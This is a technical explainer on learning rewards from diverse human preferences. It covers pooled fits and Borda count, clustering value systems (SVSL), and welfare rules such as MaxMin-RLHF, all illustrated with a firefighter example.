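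Neither kind of method can identify why a participant consistently dissents. The cause may be malice, a misread instruction or different values, and all three can produce the same answers. The cause of disagreement can also be unclear in real data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several reward-learning methods on crowd-sourced comparisons of trajectories and found that none predicted the answers well. The paper suggests that the crowd may have held several distinct preferences, but it did not test this, and carelessness could also have contributed.

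### What the pooled reward ranks highest

If people do hold different standards, a pooled fit still produces a ranking, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove which one. They define the Borda count of an option a among n options as

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the share of participants who prefer a to b, and the sum runs over all n options. It includes a itself, which counts as a tie with a share of one half. Their theorem states that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit gives a a higher score than b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

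The theorem has three conditions. Every pair must be equally likely to be compared. There must be unlimited data, so that the shares in the data equal the shares in the population. The reward class must be unrestricted, meaning the program can adjust each option's score without changing any other.

The proof starts from the best fit, where the slopes of the loss (each a predicted probability minus an actual answer) sum to zero for every option. The predicted shares for option a against all the others therefore add up to the actual shares. With one half added on both sides for the comparison of a with itself, this becomes

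Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(a) − S(b)))) = n · BC(a)

For given fitted scores S(b), the left side is the same increasing function of S(a) for every option a, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. If everyone agrees about some pairs, the best scores can be infinite, but a small penalty on large scores keeps them finite without changing this result. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, though he and several later authors assumed that the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model.

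In the fire example, error-free answers give the following shares. The last column shows the fitted scores, shifted so that their average is zero.

| Course | Share preferring it to P | Share preferring it to M | Share preferring it to R | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: follow procedure | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 | 0.27 |
| M: middle course | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
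| R: rescue at any cost | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.433 | −0.27 |

The pooled reward is highest for P, which the four participants score at 0.1. A policy that maximises this reward will always choose P, even though P leads M by only 0.27. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls this combination of fitting and maximising the "maximal Borda rule" and objects that a policy with one fixed choice cannot reflect a lack of consensus. Developers of language models usually reduce this effect by penalising the policy for moving too far from the original model, so that lower-ranked responses keep some probability.

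The average scores of the ten participants are 0.46 for P, 0.6 for M and 0.54 for R, so the pooled reward is highest for the course with the lowest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a hypothetical chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which spares the majority a small nuisance but may deprive the others of their chance to pay for college.

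They also measured what pooling does to reward models for a chatbot. Each comparison followed one of two standards, helpfulness or harmlessness, but the training data didn't show which. Human raters made the original comparisons, and a language model relabelled half of them by the opposite standard. The researchers then tested the reward models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7 per cent of cases, the model trained only on helpfulness in 52.4 per cent, and the pooled model in 25.1 per cent. On helpfulness, the pooled model was nearly as accurate as the model trained only for it (68.2 against 72.6 per cent). As a remedy, the researchers propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number.

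### Borda count as a voting rule

A defender of pooling can reply that Borda count is a respectable voting rule, studied since the eighteenth century, that gives every participant's ranking the same weight. Under the theorem's conditions, an option that everyone prefers to another also gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours options that many people find acceptable over those with intense support from a narrow majority, although critics say this rewards blandness. There is also a practical argument, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among voting rules that give points for each place in a ranking, Borda count is essentially the only one that a program can compute from pairwise shares alone.

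So a pooled reward has a definite meaning even when people disagree, as a ranking by Borda count. A group could reasonably choose that rule, but the participants in a typical dataset never did, and few of them would know that they were voting. The four who favour rescue would also lose at every fire, since the crew would follow the same reward each time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this loss of minority preferences among the known weaknesses that pooled rewards share with Borda count. Another is that participants who know the rule may gain by answering falsely.

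A small change to the example shows how the rule favors compromise. Suppose the four give procedure a weight of 0.45 and rescue 0.55. They then score M at 0.6, R at 0.55 and P at 0.45. P's Borda count is still 0.567, but M's rises to 0.633 because all ten participants now prefer M to R. M therefore gets the highest pooled reward, although six of the ten prefer P. Some people will consider this a fair compromise, while others will object that it fails to respect the majority.

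In this version, the choice between P and M also depends on R, which nobody ranks first. If the dataset contained only P and M, the pooled reward would pick P. The Borda count weights each option by how often it appears in the comparisons. If P and M appear equally often, M wins only when courses like R make up more than a fifth of the trajectories. Halpern and colleagues discuss this problem for language models, which often produce many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, but this requires defining how close two options are. The mix of trajectories usually depends on the current policy, so it can change during training even if nobody's values change.

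Merging the answers before fitting can also change the winner. Developers often replace the individual answers to a question with the majority's answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, a fit to such labels ranks options by the number of pairwise contests they win (the Copeland rule). In the modified example, P wins both of its contests by six to four, so the fit picks P instead of M. The merging step, which an engineer may see as data cleaning, therefore decides which group gets its first choice in this example.

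The voting defence weakens further when the reward class is restricted, as it almost always is for trajectories. The program cannot adjust one trajectory's score without affecting other trajectories that share some of its steps. If the reward for the original ten participants has to be a weighted sum of procedure and rescue, the best pooled fit gives procedure a weight of 0.27 and rescue −0.27. These weights reproduce the fitted scores in the table, yet all ten participants give rescue a positive weight.

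A new course might follow procedure as well as M does but rescue more people, with values of 0.6 and 0.7. All ten people would prefer it to M, but the pooled reward ranks it below M. In this case the researcher can fix the problem by having everyone compare the new course with the other three, which makes the fitted weight on rescue positive.

More comparisons don't always help. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the fitted reward can rank an option below one that everybody likes less, even if the data contain every participant's answer about every pair. A single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and a unanimous preference between two options with similar features may have too little influence on those weights.

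## Shared meanings of values and a few groups with different priorities

In the fire example, the pooled fit gave rescue a negative weight because a single set of weights had to fit two opposite sets of priorities. Two sets of weights, 0.7 and 0.3 for the six and 0.1 and 0.9 for the four, fit every answer. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. They argue that a single value system can misrepresent a diverse society. They also expect people who grew up in the same surroundings to have similar priorities, so a fairly small number of value systems may be enough.

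### The value system of a society

In their model, a society's value system consists of one grounding, a list of value systems built on it, and an assignment of each participant to one value system on the list. The assignment divides the participants into clusters. The list can range from a single entry, which gives the shortest description of the society, to one entry per participant, which gives the most accurate.

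The 2025 paper deals with single choices, such as choosing one train trip over another. In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the model to trajectories by giving each value its own reward function.

The model needs a common grounding because two participants' weights would not be comparable without one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues support this assumption by citing sociologists such as Durkheim and Parsons, who used "socialization" for the way a society reproduces its values over time. They admit that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

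### Measuring the fit

Each participant compares pairs of trajectories overall and on each value, and different participants may see different pairs. The basic measure is discordance, the share of pairs on which two rankings differ. If Dⱼ is the set of pairs that participant j compared, the discordance of rankings X and Y is

dⱼ(X, Y) = (number of pairs in Dⱼ that X and Y order differently) / (number of pairs in Dⱼ)

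Either ranking can be the participant's own answers or one that the program derives from learned scores. With n participants, the three other measures are

coherence of value v = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ dⱼ(learned ranking for v, j's answers about v)

representativeness = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ dⱼ(value system of j's cluster, j's overall answers)

conciseness = min over k ≠ l of (1/n) Σⱼ dⱼ(value system k, value system l)

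A grounding's coherence is the average coherence of its values. Conciseness depends on the two most similar value systems, so it is high only if all the value systems lead to clearly different answers. Conciseness is undefined when there is only one cluster. Each participant has the same influence on these averages, however many pairs they compared.

Suppose the program describes all ten people in the fire example by one value system with weights 0.7 and 0.3, which ranks the courses P, M, R. It orders every pair as the six do and no pair as the four do, so

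representativeness = 1 − (6 × 0 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 0.6

No single ranking does better, because the six are the majority on every pair. Adding a second value system for the four, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, raises representativeness to 1. The two value systems order all three pairs differently, so conciseness is also 1. If the program split the six into two clusters, with weights of 0.7 and 0.65 on procedure, representativeness would stay at 1, but conciseness would fall to 0 because both new clusters rank the courses P, M, R.

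The measures depend only on the order of the trajectories. Any weight on procedure above 0.6 represents the six perfectly, so the program can reach a representativeness of 1 without finding their true weights. Ties are also a problem because, under the 2025 definition, the program reproduces a tie only if it gives both options exactly the same score, which a neural network almost never does.

The program no longer pools people's priorities, but it still fits one reward per value to everyone's answers about that value, and coherence measures how well that reward fits them. Suppose the four take "rescue" to mean that everybody comes out alive, including the firefighters, and so rank the courses P, M, R on rescue, while the six rank them R, M, P. The best common ranking for rescue follows the six and has a coherence of 0.6. If all ten agree about procedure, the grounding as a whole has a coherence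 of 0.8. If the four care mostly about rescue in their own sense, they will prefer P overall, and the program will wrongly infer that they care mostly about procedure.

A low coherence can at least alert the researcher to such a problem. The formal model assumes that some grounding has a coherence close to 1, but the program returns the grounding with the highest coherence it can find, even if that is only 0.8.

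### How many groups

More clusters can only raise the best possible representativeness, but they tend to lower conciseness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combine the two measures into a single score. In 2025 they chose the clustering that maximises

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

This measure adapts the Dunn index from cluster analysis, which divides the smallest distance between clusters by the largest distance within a cluster. Many other clustering measures need the distance between two members, in this case participants, but two participants who judged different pairs of trajectories can't be compared directly. A learned value system can rank any pair, so the program can compare it with any participant's answers.

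In 2026 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues switched to minimising

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

They based this on the Ray-Turi index, which divides the distance within clusters by the distance between them. They added 1 to the conciseness because it often falls to 0 and they wanted representativeness to matter more. The denominator therefore lies between 1 and 2, so even perfect conciseness can only halve the score, whereas under the 2025 formula, halving the conciseness always halves the score.

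The choice of formula can determine whether a minority gets its own value system. Suppose 40 per cent of a large crowd, the procedure group, rank the courses P, M, R, and 30 per cent rank them R, M, P. The other 30 per cent are moderates, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and rank them M, P, R. Everyone answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time. With two value systems, the moderates join the procedure group, which agrees with them on two of the three pairs. With three, everyone has a value system that fits, but two of the three systems differ only on whether P is better than M.

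| | Representativeness | Conciseness | 2025 score (higher is better) | 2026 score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two value systems | 0.82 | 1 | 5.6 | 0.090 |
| Three value systems | 0.90 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.075 |

Two value systems are better than three under the 2025 score, and the moderates count as supporters of procedure. The moderates get their own value system under the 2026 score, making three better than two, once they make up more than about 19 per cent of the crowd in this example.

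Neither formula has a deeper justification. In 2025 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues called their choice obvious but said it needed experimental support, and in 2026 they left the analysis of alternatives to future work. Both formulas fail when the answers contain no errors, because a perfect fit makes the 2025 formula divide by zero and makes the 2026 score zero regardless of conciseness.

### Learning meanings and priorities together

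The full problem has two levels. Write G for the grounding, W for the weights of the value systems, L for their number and β for the assignment of participants. The program has to choose

W, L and β with the best trade-off score, given G

subject to G having the highest possible coherence

Coherence takes priority, so the program is not allowed to distort what "procedure" means in order to predict overall preferences better. Learning the grounding first, fixing it, and then looking for weights can fail, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show with a small counterexample.

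A participant compares three items on two values. On the first value, the order is e₁, e₃, e₂, and on the second it is e₂, e₃, e₁. Overall, the participant prefers e₁ to e₂ and e₂ to e₃. Both groundings in the table reproduce all the answers about single values, so both have a coherence of 1. The pairs in brackets are the scores on the first and second values.

| Item | Grounding 1 | Total at weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Grounding 2 | Total at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
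|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| e₂ | (0, 1) | 0.40 | (0, 1) | 0.40 |
| e₃ | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.46 |

Under grounding 1, the weights 0.6 and 0.4 give the participant's overall order. Under grounding 2, no weights do. To rank e₁ above e₂, the first weight must be larger than the second. To rank e₂ above e₃, the weights must satisfy

w₂ > 0.3 w₁ + 0.7 w₂

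which means that w₂ is larger than w₁, a contradiction. A program that learned from the single-value answers alone could easily settle on grounding 2 and then fail to represent a participant whose preferences do fit a weighted sum.

The difficulty arises because answers about single values determine the order of the items on each value but not the size of the gaps between them. Overall answers help to determine the gaps, so the program has to use both kinds together. One test used real travellers' choices between train trips, with one value system for everyone and value comparisons that the researchers derived from the trips' attributes. In that test, fixing the grounding first lowered representativeness from 0.807 to 0.750.

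Joint learning still doesn't fix the unit of each value, and the weights depend on the units. If the program halves all the scores on the first value in grounding 1, the coherence is still 1, but the weights on that value that give the participant's order shift from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.67–0.82. In the firefighter simulation, the networks could only produce rewards between −1 and 1 for each value, which limits how much the units can vary.

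### The clustering algorithm

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their algorithm SVSL, for social value system learning. It uses one neural network per value. For trajectories, each network takes in features of a state and an action and returns the reward for its value. The program also keeps several sets of weights, up to a maximum number that the researcher chooses. It computes each set from unrestricted numbers ω by the softmax formula

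wᵢ = exp(ωᵢ) / Σₖ exp(ωₖ)

so the weights are always positive and sum to one. With the right grounding, a course that is better on one value and no worse on the other therefore always scores higher, which the pooled fit did not guarantee. But the formula also rules out any participant who wants less of a value.

The groups are not known in advance, so the program finds them with expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between two steps. It assigns each participant to the cluster whose value system best represents their answers, then adjusts the weights and the networks to fit the new assignment better. The procedure comes from MaxMin-RLHF, which trains one policy for all its clusters.

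For the fire crew, suppose the program already has the scores on procedure and rescue and starts with weights on procedure of 0.8 in cluster A and 0.55 in cluster B. These weights rank the courses P, M, R in cluster A and M, P, R in cluster B. The six's answers match A's ranking on all three pairs and B's on two, so they join A. The four's answers match A's ranking on none and B's on one (M over P), so they join B. The program then refits B to the four's answers alone. Since they prefer R to M, B's weight on rescue rises from 0.45 to above 0.6. Both clusters then fit their members' answers perfectly, and nobody changes cluster.

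Methods that estimate reliability would have treated the four as adversaries. SVSL gives them their own value system because it treats any consistent disagreement about overall preferences as a difference in priorities. For the same reason, it would also give a separate value system to a group that had misread the instructions or was trying to mislead the program. A participant who answers at random joins whichever cluster fits slightly better.

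**What the refitting minimises.** The total loss has three parts:

L = L_fit − L_sep + Σᵢ λᵢ Lᵢ

L_fit is the cross-entropy loss on the overall answers, where the program predicts each participant's answers from the value system of their cluster. L_sep measures how far apart the clusters' predictions are. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a smooth measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when two value systems predict the same probabilities. Conciseness would not work here because it counts reversed pairs, and a small change in the weights usually reverses none, so it wouldn't show which way to adjust them. In 2025 the program applied the divergence to the two most similar clusters, and in 2026 it added up the divergences between all clusters.

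Lᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on the answers about value i, and the multiplier λᵢ determines how much that loss counts. Both papers print a minus sign before this last term, but minimising the total would then reward getting the meanings of the values wrong. The term must be added to penalise errors in the grounding, and the detailed algorithm listing that accompanies the 2026 paper does add it.

The multipliers put coherence first. For each value, the program records the highest coherence it has reached. When coherence drops below this level, the program raises that value's multiplier, so that errors about the value count more in the next round. When coherence returns to its highest level, the multiplier slowly shrinks. The program doesn't aim for a loss of zero, because the cross-entropy loss only approaches zero as the score differences grow without limit. In 2026 the program raised only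 the multiplier of the value furthest below its best level.

When the multipliers stayed fixed at a low level on the train data, representativeness with one value system rose from 0.807 to 0.895, but coherence on travel time fell from 1 to 0.642. The network for travel time had shifted towards whatever helped to predict the overall choices.

Expectation-maximization can get stuck at a bad starting point. If both clusters in the fire example start with a weight on procedure above 0.6, both rank the courses P, M, R and reproduce none of the answers of the four. A program that assigns participants by the share of answers reproduced then has no basis for separating the four from the six. If it puts all ten in one cluster, refitting moves the weight on procedure to about 0.77, which is still above 0.6, so the next assignment is the same.

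To get out of such situations, the program keeps several candidate solutions in memory, between four and eight in the experiments. At each step it picks one, favouring better solutions, and sometimes mutates it. A mutation may remove a cluster and reassign its members at random, or add a cluster and move each participant into it with a probability of 10 per cent. It also adds random noise to the networks and the weights, with more noise the further the solution is from perfect. The program then runs a few rounds of assignment and refitting. In the fire example, a new cluster that happened to receive mostly supporters of rescue would adapt to them, and the rest of the four would then join it.

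The new solution replaces an old one if it is better on at least one of four criteria (coherence, number of clusters, conciseness and representativeness) and no worse on the others. When the memory is full, the program first considers removing the solutions with the most clusters, but it always keeps the one with the best coherence and the one with the best trade-off score.

Even so, in the 2025 experiments the program always ended up with as many clusters as the researchers allowed, so they in effect set the number by choosing the maximum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the result to the assignment step, which sends each participant to the best-fitting cluster without regard to conciseness.

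In 2026 they therefore had the program merge clusters with nearly identical weights. If two clusters differ by less than 0.05 on every value, the program moves the smaller one's members into the larger. This rule compares only the weights, not the rankings they produce. In the fire example, clusters with weights of 0.7 and 0.62 on procedure both rank the courses P, M, R, but the program keeps them separate. It merges clusters with weights of 0.62 and 0.58, although the first ranks P above M and the second ranks M above P.

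The 2026 version also treats "A is better" as a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, and "B is better" as 0.1 instead of 0, to keep the networks from fitting the answers too closely. When everyone in a cluster agrees on a pair, the ideal score difference is therefore log 9, or about 2.2, however much its members care.

### Learning from new trajectories

SVSL learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and policies trained on its rewards performed badly in both 2026 simulations. The online version, SVSL-P, keeps collecting comparisons of new trajectories while it trains the policy.

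It begins by running SVSL on a fixed collection until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85. It then repeats the following steps:

1. The program picks the weights of one cluster at random, takes an action that the current policy recommends for those weights (or occasionally a random action), and stores what happened.
2. At regular intervals, it selects pairs of trajectories from the stored experience and asks a random group of participants which is better overall and on each value.
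3. It reassigns the participants to clusters, refits the weights and the networks, and recalculates the rewards of the stored experience.
4. After every action, it also updates the policy, using the current rewards.

All the clusters share one policy network, which takes a cluster's weights as an additional input. For each state, action and set of weights, the network estimates the future total of each value's rewards. The program multiplies these totals by the weights, adds them up and chooses the action with the highest sum. To get a cluster's policy, one enters its weights. In the fire example, the weights 0.7 and 0.3 would lead to P, and 0.1 and 0.9 to R. Experience gathered for one cluster can also help train the policy for the others, since what the crew finds out about a burning building is useful whatever its priorities. When the program revises a cluster's weights, it doesn't have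 to train a new policy from scratch.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built SVSL-P on PbMORL, an existing algorithm that learns policies for all possible weights. PbMORL requires someone to compare trajectories from the standpoint of arbitrary weights, including ones they don't hold. SVSL-P asks participants only about their own priorities and what the values mean to them, questions that are much easier to answer.

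The method still asks far too many questions for people to answer. In the firefighter simulation, the program asked 11 of the 15 simulated participants to compare 300 pairs each every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. With three questions per pair, that is nearly four million answers, or an average of about 264,000 per participant. At three seconds per answer, a real person would need 220 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will require fewer questions.

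Weighted sums also limit the policies, because they can rule out some Pareto-optimal courses of action. A course of action is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better on one value without being worse on another. All three of the fire crew's courses are Pareto-optimal, and M is the best choice for anyone whose weight on procedure is between 0.4 and 0.6. If M scored only 0.4 on both values, it would still be Pareto-optimal, but no weights would make it the best choice, because either P or R would always score at least 0.5. No value system would then fit participants who preferred this compromise to both extremes, however many clusters the researcher allowed.

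In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir avoid this problem by leaving out the weights. They also study firefighters and use one reward per value, but they compute all the Pareto-optimal policies and let the organisation's decision-makers pick one. Their list would include the compromise, but not how many people prefer each policy, which the clusters show.

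Each cluster's weights are the same in every situation. But a firefighter might put procedure first in a building that is probably empty and rescue first when children are inside. A program with fixed weights can account for this only by adjusting the rewards for the values themselves, which are the same for everyone. In *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025) propose a model in which the value system depends on the context. They also name such value systems as a subject for future work on societies.

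SVSL-P returns one policy for each cluster. This is enough for a navigation system, which can offer different routes to different drivers. But a fire crew can follow only one policy at each fire, and neither the weights nor the sizes of the clusters determine whether the crew should follow the policy for the cluster of six people or the one for the cluster of four.

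## Separate rewards combined by an explicit rule

When one policy has to serve everyone, someone must decide how to weigh people's conflicting rewards. Some researchers want developers to make this decision openly. These researchers learn a separate reward for each person or group and then apply a welfare rule, a formula that turns several people's scores for an option into one score.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that a pooled fit makes the same decision implicitly, because the fitting procedure determines how conflicting preferences combine. In their example, half of a population scores options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every comparison splits evenly, so a pooled reward scores all three options the same. The program may then choose A or C by chance, each of which half the population scores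 at 0. A program that has both rewards can choose B, which everyone scores at 0.5.

### Sum, minimum and product

With S₁(x) to Sₙ(x) for the scores that n participants give option x, the main rules are

sum = S₁(x) + S₂(x) + … + Sₙ(x)

minimum = the lowest of S₁(x), …, Sₙ(x)

Nash product = S₁(x) × S₂(x) × … × Sₙ(x)

Under the sum, a large gain for one person can outweigh small losses for many. The minimum depends only on whoever is worst off. The product, which needs positive scores, is a compromise between the two. It rises with each person's score, but the same gain raises it more when it goes to someone with a low score. The lexicographic minimum refines the plain minimum by comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, and so on. If the six people who favour procedure scored a new course at 0.8 and the four who favour rescue scored it at 0.6, the plain minimum would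 rate it no higher than M, but the lexicographic minimum would rank it above M.

The table applies the rules to the fire crew. It shows averages instead of sums, and the tenth root of the product instead of the product itself, neither of which changes the ranking.

| Course | Average | Minimum | Tenth root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: follow procedure | 0.46 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| M: middle course | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
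| R: rescue at any cost | 0.54 | 0.3 | 0.47 |

All the rules pick M, whereas the pooled reward picked P. The rules would disagree if supporters of procedure made up a larger share of the crowd. The sum switches to P when their share exceeds 83 per cent, and the product switches at 92 per cent. The minimum still picks M as long as at least one supporter of rescue remains.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for the sum in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility, which means that a person values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible scores. He assumed the same of the collective preferences, and that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody is. It follows that the collective score is a weighted sum of the individual scores, plus a constant. These assumptions do not determine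 the weights, so giving everyone equal weight requires a further argument and a common scale for their scores.

The assumption about collective preferences is the easiest to dispute. If M is unavailable, choosing R at every fire maximises the sum, because R's average is 0.54 and P's is 0.46. Tossing a coin between P and R maximises the minimum. Each group then expects a score of 0.5, whereas always choosing P or always choosing R leaves one group with 0.3 or less. A gamble also maximises the product, with P chosen at three fires out of eight. Expected utility never ranks a gamble above all of its possible outcomes, so anyone who thinks the coin toss is fairer has to reject Harsanyi's assumption about collective preferences.

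Changes of scale also affect the rules differently. If the program multiplied the six people's scores by 4, P would have the highest sum, but M would still have the highest product. Adding a constant to one person's scores never changes which option has the highest sum, but it can change which has the highest product, and comparisons don't determine that constant. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed number to every reward to keep it positive, and acknowledge that a different number may lead to a different policy. The larger the number, the more the product behaves like the sum. All these rules therefore rely on conventions about scale, and it is disputed whether different people's scores are comparable at all.

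### Merging the weights

When participants share a grounding and their rewards are weighted sums, adding up rewards is the same as averaging weights. If participant j gives value i the weight wⱼᵢ, and rᵢ(x) is option x's score on that value, then

(1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ wⱼᵢ rᵢ(x) = Σᵢ w̄ᵢ rᵢ(x)

where w̄ᵢ is the average weight on value i. In the fire example, the average weights are 0.46 on procedure and 0.54 on rescue, and they give the averages in the table. The pooled fit, by contrast, gave weights of 0.27 and −0.27. So a program that uses the sum can train on one ordinary reward, provided it has first estimated the participants' weights. The minimum and the product have no such shortcut, since they depend on how each group fares.

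Lera-Leri and colleagues merge value systems directly, by a method called ℓp-regression. For two values, it amounts to choosing the merged weight w that minimises

Σⱼ |wⱼ − w|^p

where wⱼ is participant j's weight on the first value. The exponent p sets how much large disagreements count. At p = 1, the solution is the median, which is 0.7 for the fire crew, so the majority gets its own weights and the crew follows P. At p = 2, it is the average, 0.46, and the crew follows M. As p grows without limit, the solution approaches 0.4, halfway between the two extremes, however many people stand on each side. The choice switches from P to M at a p of about 1.25.

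People in this field call p = 1 the utilitarian setting and the limit the egalitarian one. These names are easy to misread because p = 1 minimises the total distance between weights. Here it leads to P, although M has the highest sum of people's scores.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) compares ℓp-regression with a method that maximises the sum of utilities within groups of participants. In one case study, the utilitarian setting produced the widest range of utilities, some of them very low. The egalitarian setting kept every participant's utility between −12.33 and −8, but most participants had lower utility than under the group-based method.

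### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to language models. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single pooled reward. Under their assumptions, the pooled reward's predicted probabilities are the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. A group whose answers differ from the average must therefore have a reward that differs from the pooled one. For linear rewards, they prove that

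distance between the pooled and the group's weights ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the data, and D is an upper limit on the size of the features. With two groups, ε is the distance between their answer probabilities. With more groups, it measures how far the most distinctive group differs from the rest. The bound is larger for small groups with unusual preferences.

They then derive a bound on the alignment gap, which is how much less value a group gets from the policy trained on the pooled reward than from its own best policy. The printed formula seems to drop a square in the last step of the proof, so the bound's exact size is doubtful. A more important limitation is that every shared policy leaves a gap when groups have different best policies. In the fire example, compared with their favourite course, the six lose nothing and the four lose 0.8 under P, while the six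 lose 0.1 and the four lose 0.3 under M. The result shows that a pooled reward can't give every group its best policy, but the minimum can't either, so the case for the minimum has to rest on how it distributes the losses.

Their objective is to find the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of E[Sᵤ] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where E[Sᵤ] is group u's expected score. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, and β sets its strength. The program first sorts people into clusters and learns a reward for each. It then repeats two steps: it finds the group with the lowest expected score under the current policy, and it updates the policy to raise that group's score. A crew that started with P would first move towards R, for the sake of the four, until the six became the worst-off group. After that, the updates would keep it close to M.

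In a small experiment with the language model GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. A model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. A review can be both, so the experiment didn't test a real conflict between preferences.

A larger experiment used the model Tulu2-7B and pairs of groups with opposite preferences. In one pair, for example, one group wanted answers that a schoolchild could understand and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. GPT-4 simulated the human judges. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted about 67 per cent of one group's preferences and 70 per cent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72 per cent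 of the majority's preferences and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The clustering step assigned all the simulated users to the right group after four rounds.

The next table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's. GPT-4 judged the answers by each group's wishes in turn. In the last column, the group named first is the majority.

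| The two groups' wishes | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For schoolchildren / for specialists | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority does badly under a pooled reward learned from groups of unequal size. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe their clustering data as evenly split between the groups, so max-min is most fairly compared with the pooled model trained on equal groups. Max-min's advantage over that model is between 0.8 and 8 percentage points. The test used only 50 instructions, and if each counts once, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points.

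The researchers test their method on trajectories only in a simulated grid, where a vehicle distributes goods to two groups. When the program considers only one group's preferences, the vehicle serves that group, while the max-min route is meant to serve both. They illustrate the routes but give no measurements.

### What a welfare rule costs in data

Separate rewards need more data than a pooled one, because each group's reward must be estimated from that group's own comparisons. Zhong and colleagues reduce the amount needed by assuming that the groups' rewards have a common structure. Each reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and every group's weights are a combination of the same r underlying directions, with r much smaller than d. The method uses everyone's comparisons to learn the directions and each group's own comparisons to learn how much that group cares about each direction.

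With G groups and n comparisons per group, the error in each group's reward is, with probability 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, at most

√( (r² + d r² log d / G + log(G/δ)) / n )

The term with d shrinks as the number of groups grows, because data from all the groups helps estimate the directions. Learning each reward separately would give an error of order √(d/n).

The estimates remain uncertain, so the program works with a set of plausible rewards for each group. It computes the lowest welfare each policy could have under these rewards and chooses the policy with the highest result. This prevents a policy from winning just because there is little data about it. Zhong and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's shortfall from the best possible welfare has the same upper bound for the sum, the minimum and the product. By this measure, no rule requires substantially more data than the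 others, so developers can choose between them on ethical grounds.

The main proof covers single choices, such as one response to a prompt, and Zhong and colleagues extend it to whole trajectories. The proof assumes that people answer honestly and that each answer's group is known. Discovering the groups from the data, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, adds a source of error that the guarantee does not cover.

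Zhong and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with 24 groups, 3 situations and 9 possible actions, where the groups had incompatible rewards that a single reward couldn't represent. Half of the groups gave between 150 and 3,000 comparisons each, depending on the run, and the other half gave twice as many. The researchers compared their method with two pooled fits, one that counted every answer equally and one that counted every group equally. Their method came closest to the best possible Nash product throughout. Both pooled fits fell far short however much data they had, so correcting for groups that answer more often wasn't enough.

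Their welfare rules give every group the same weight, whatever its size. If the fire crew's six and four members counted as two equal groups, M and R would tie under the sum at 1.2 each, whereas M would win if each person counted equally. Whoever defines the groups can therefore affect the outcome even after everyone has agreed to use the sum.

### Voting on trajectories

Voting rules use only people's rankings, so they don't need comparable scores. Kenneth Arrow's theorem limits what they can achieve. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

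- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Reward learning can avoid the theorem in several ways. Welfare rules use scores as well as rankings, but they require comparing scores across people. Borda count drops the condition that the choice between two options must not depend on other options, which is why removing R could change the choice between P and M.

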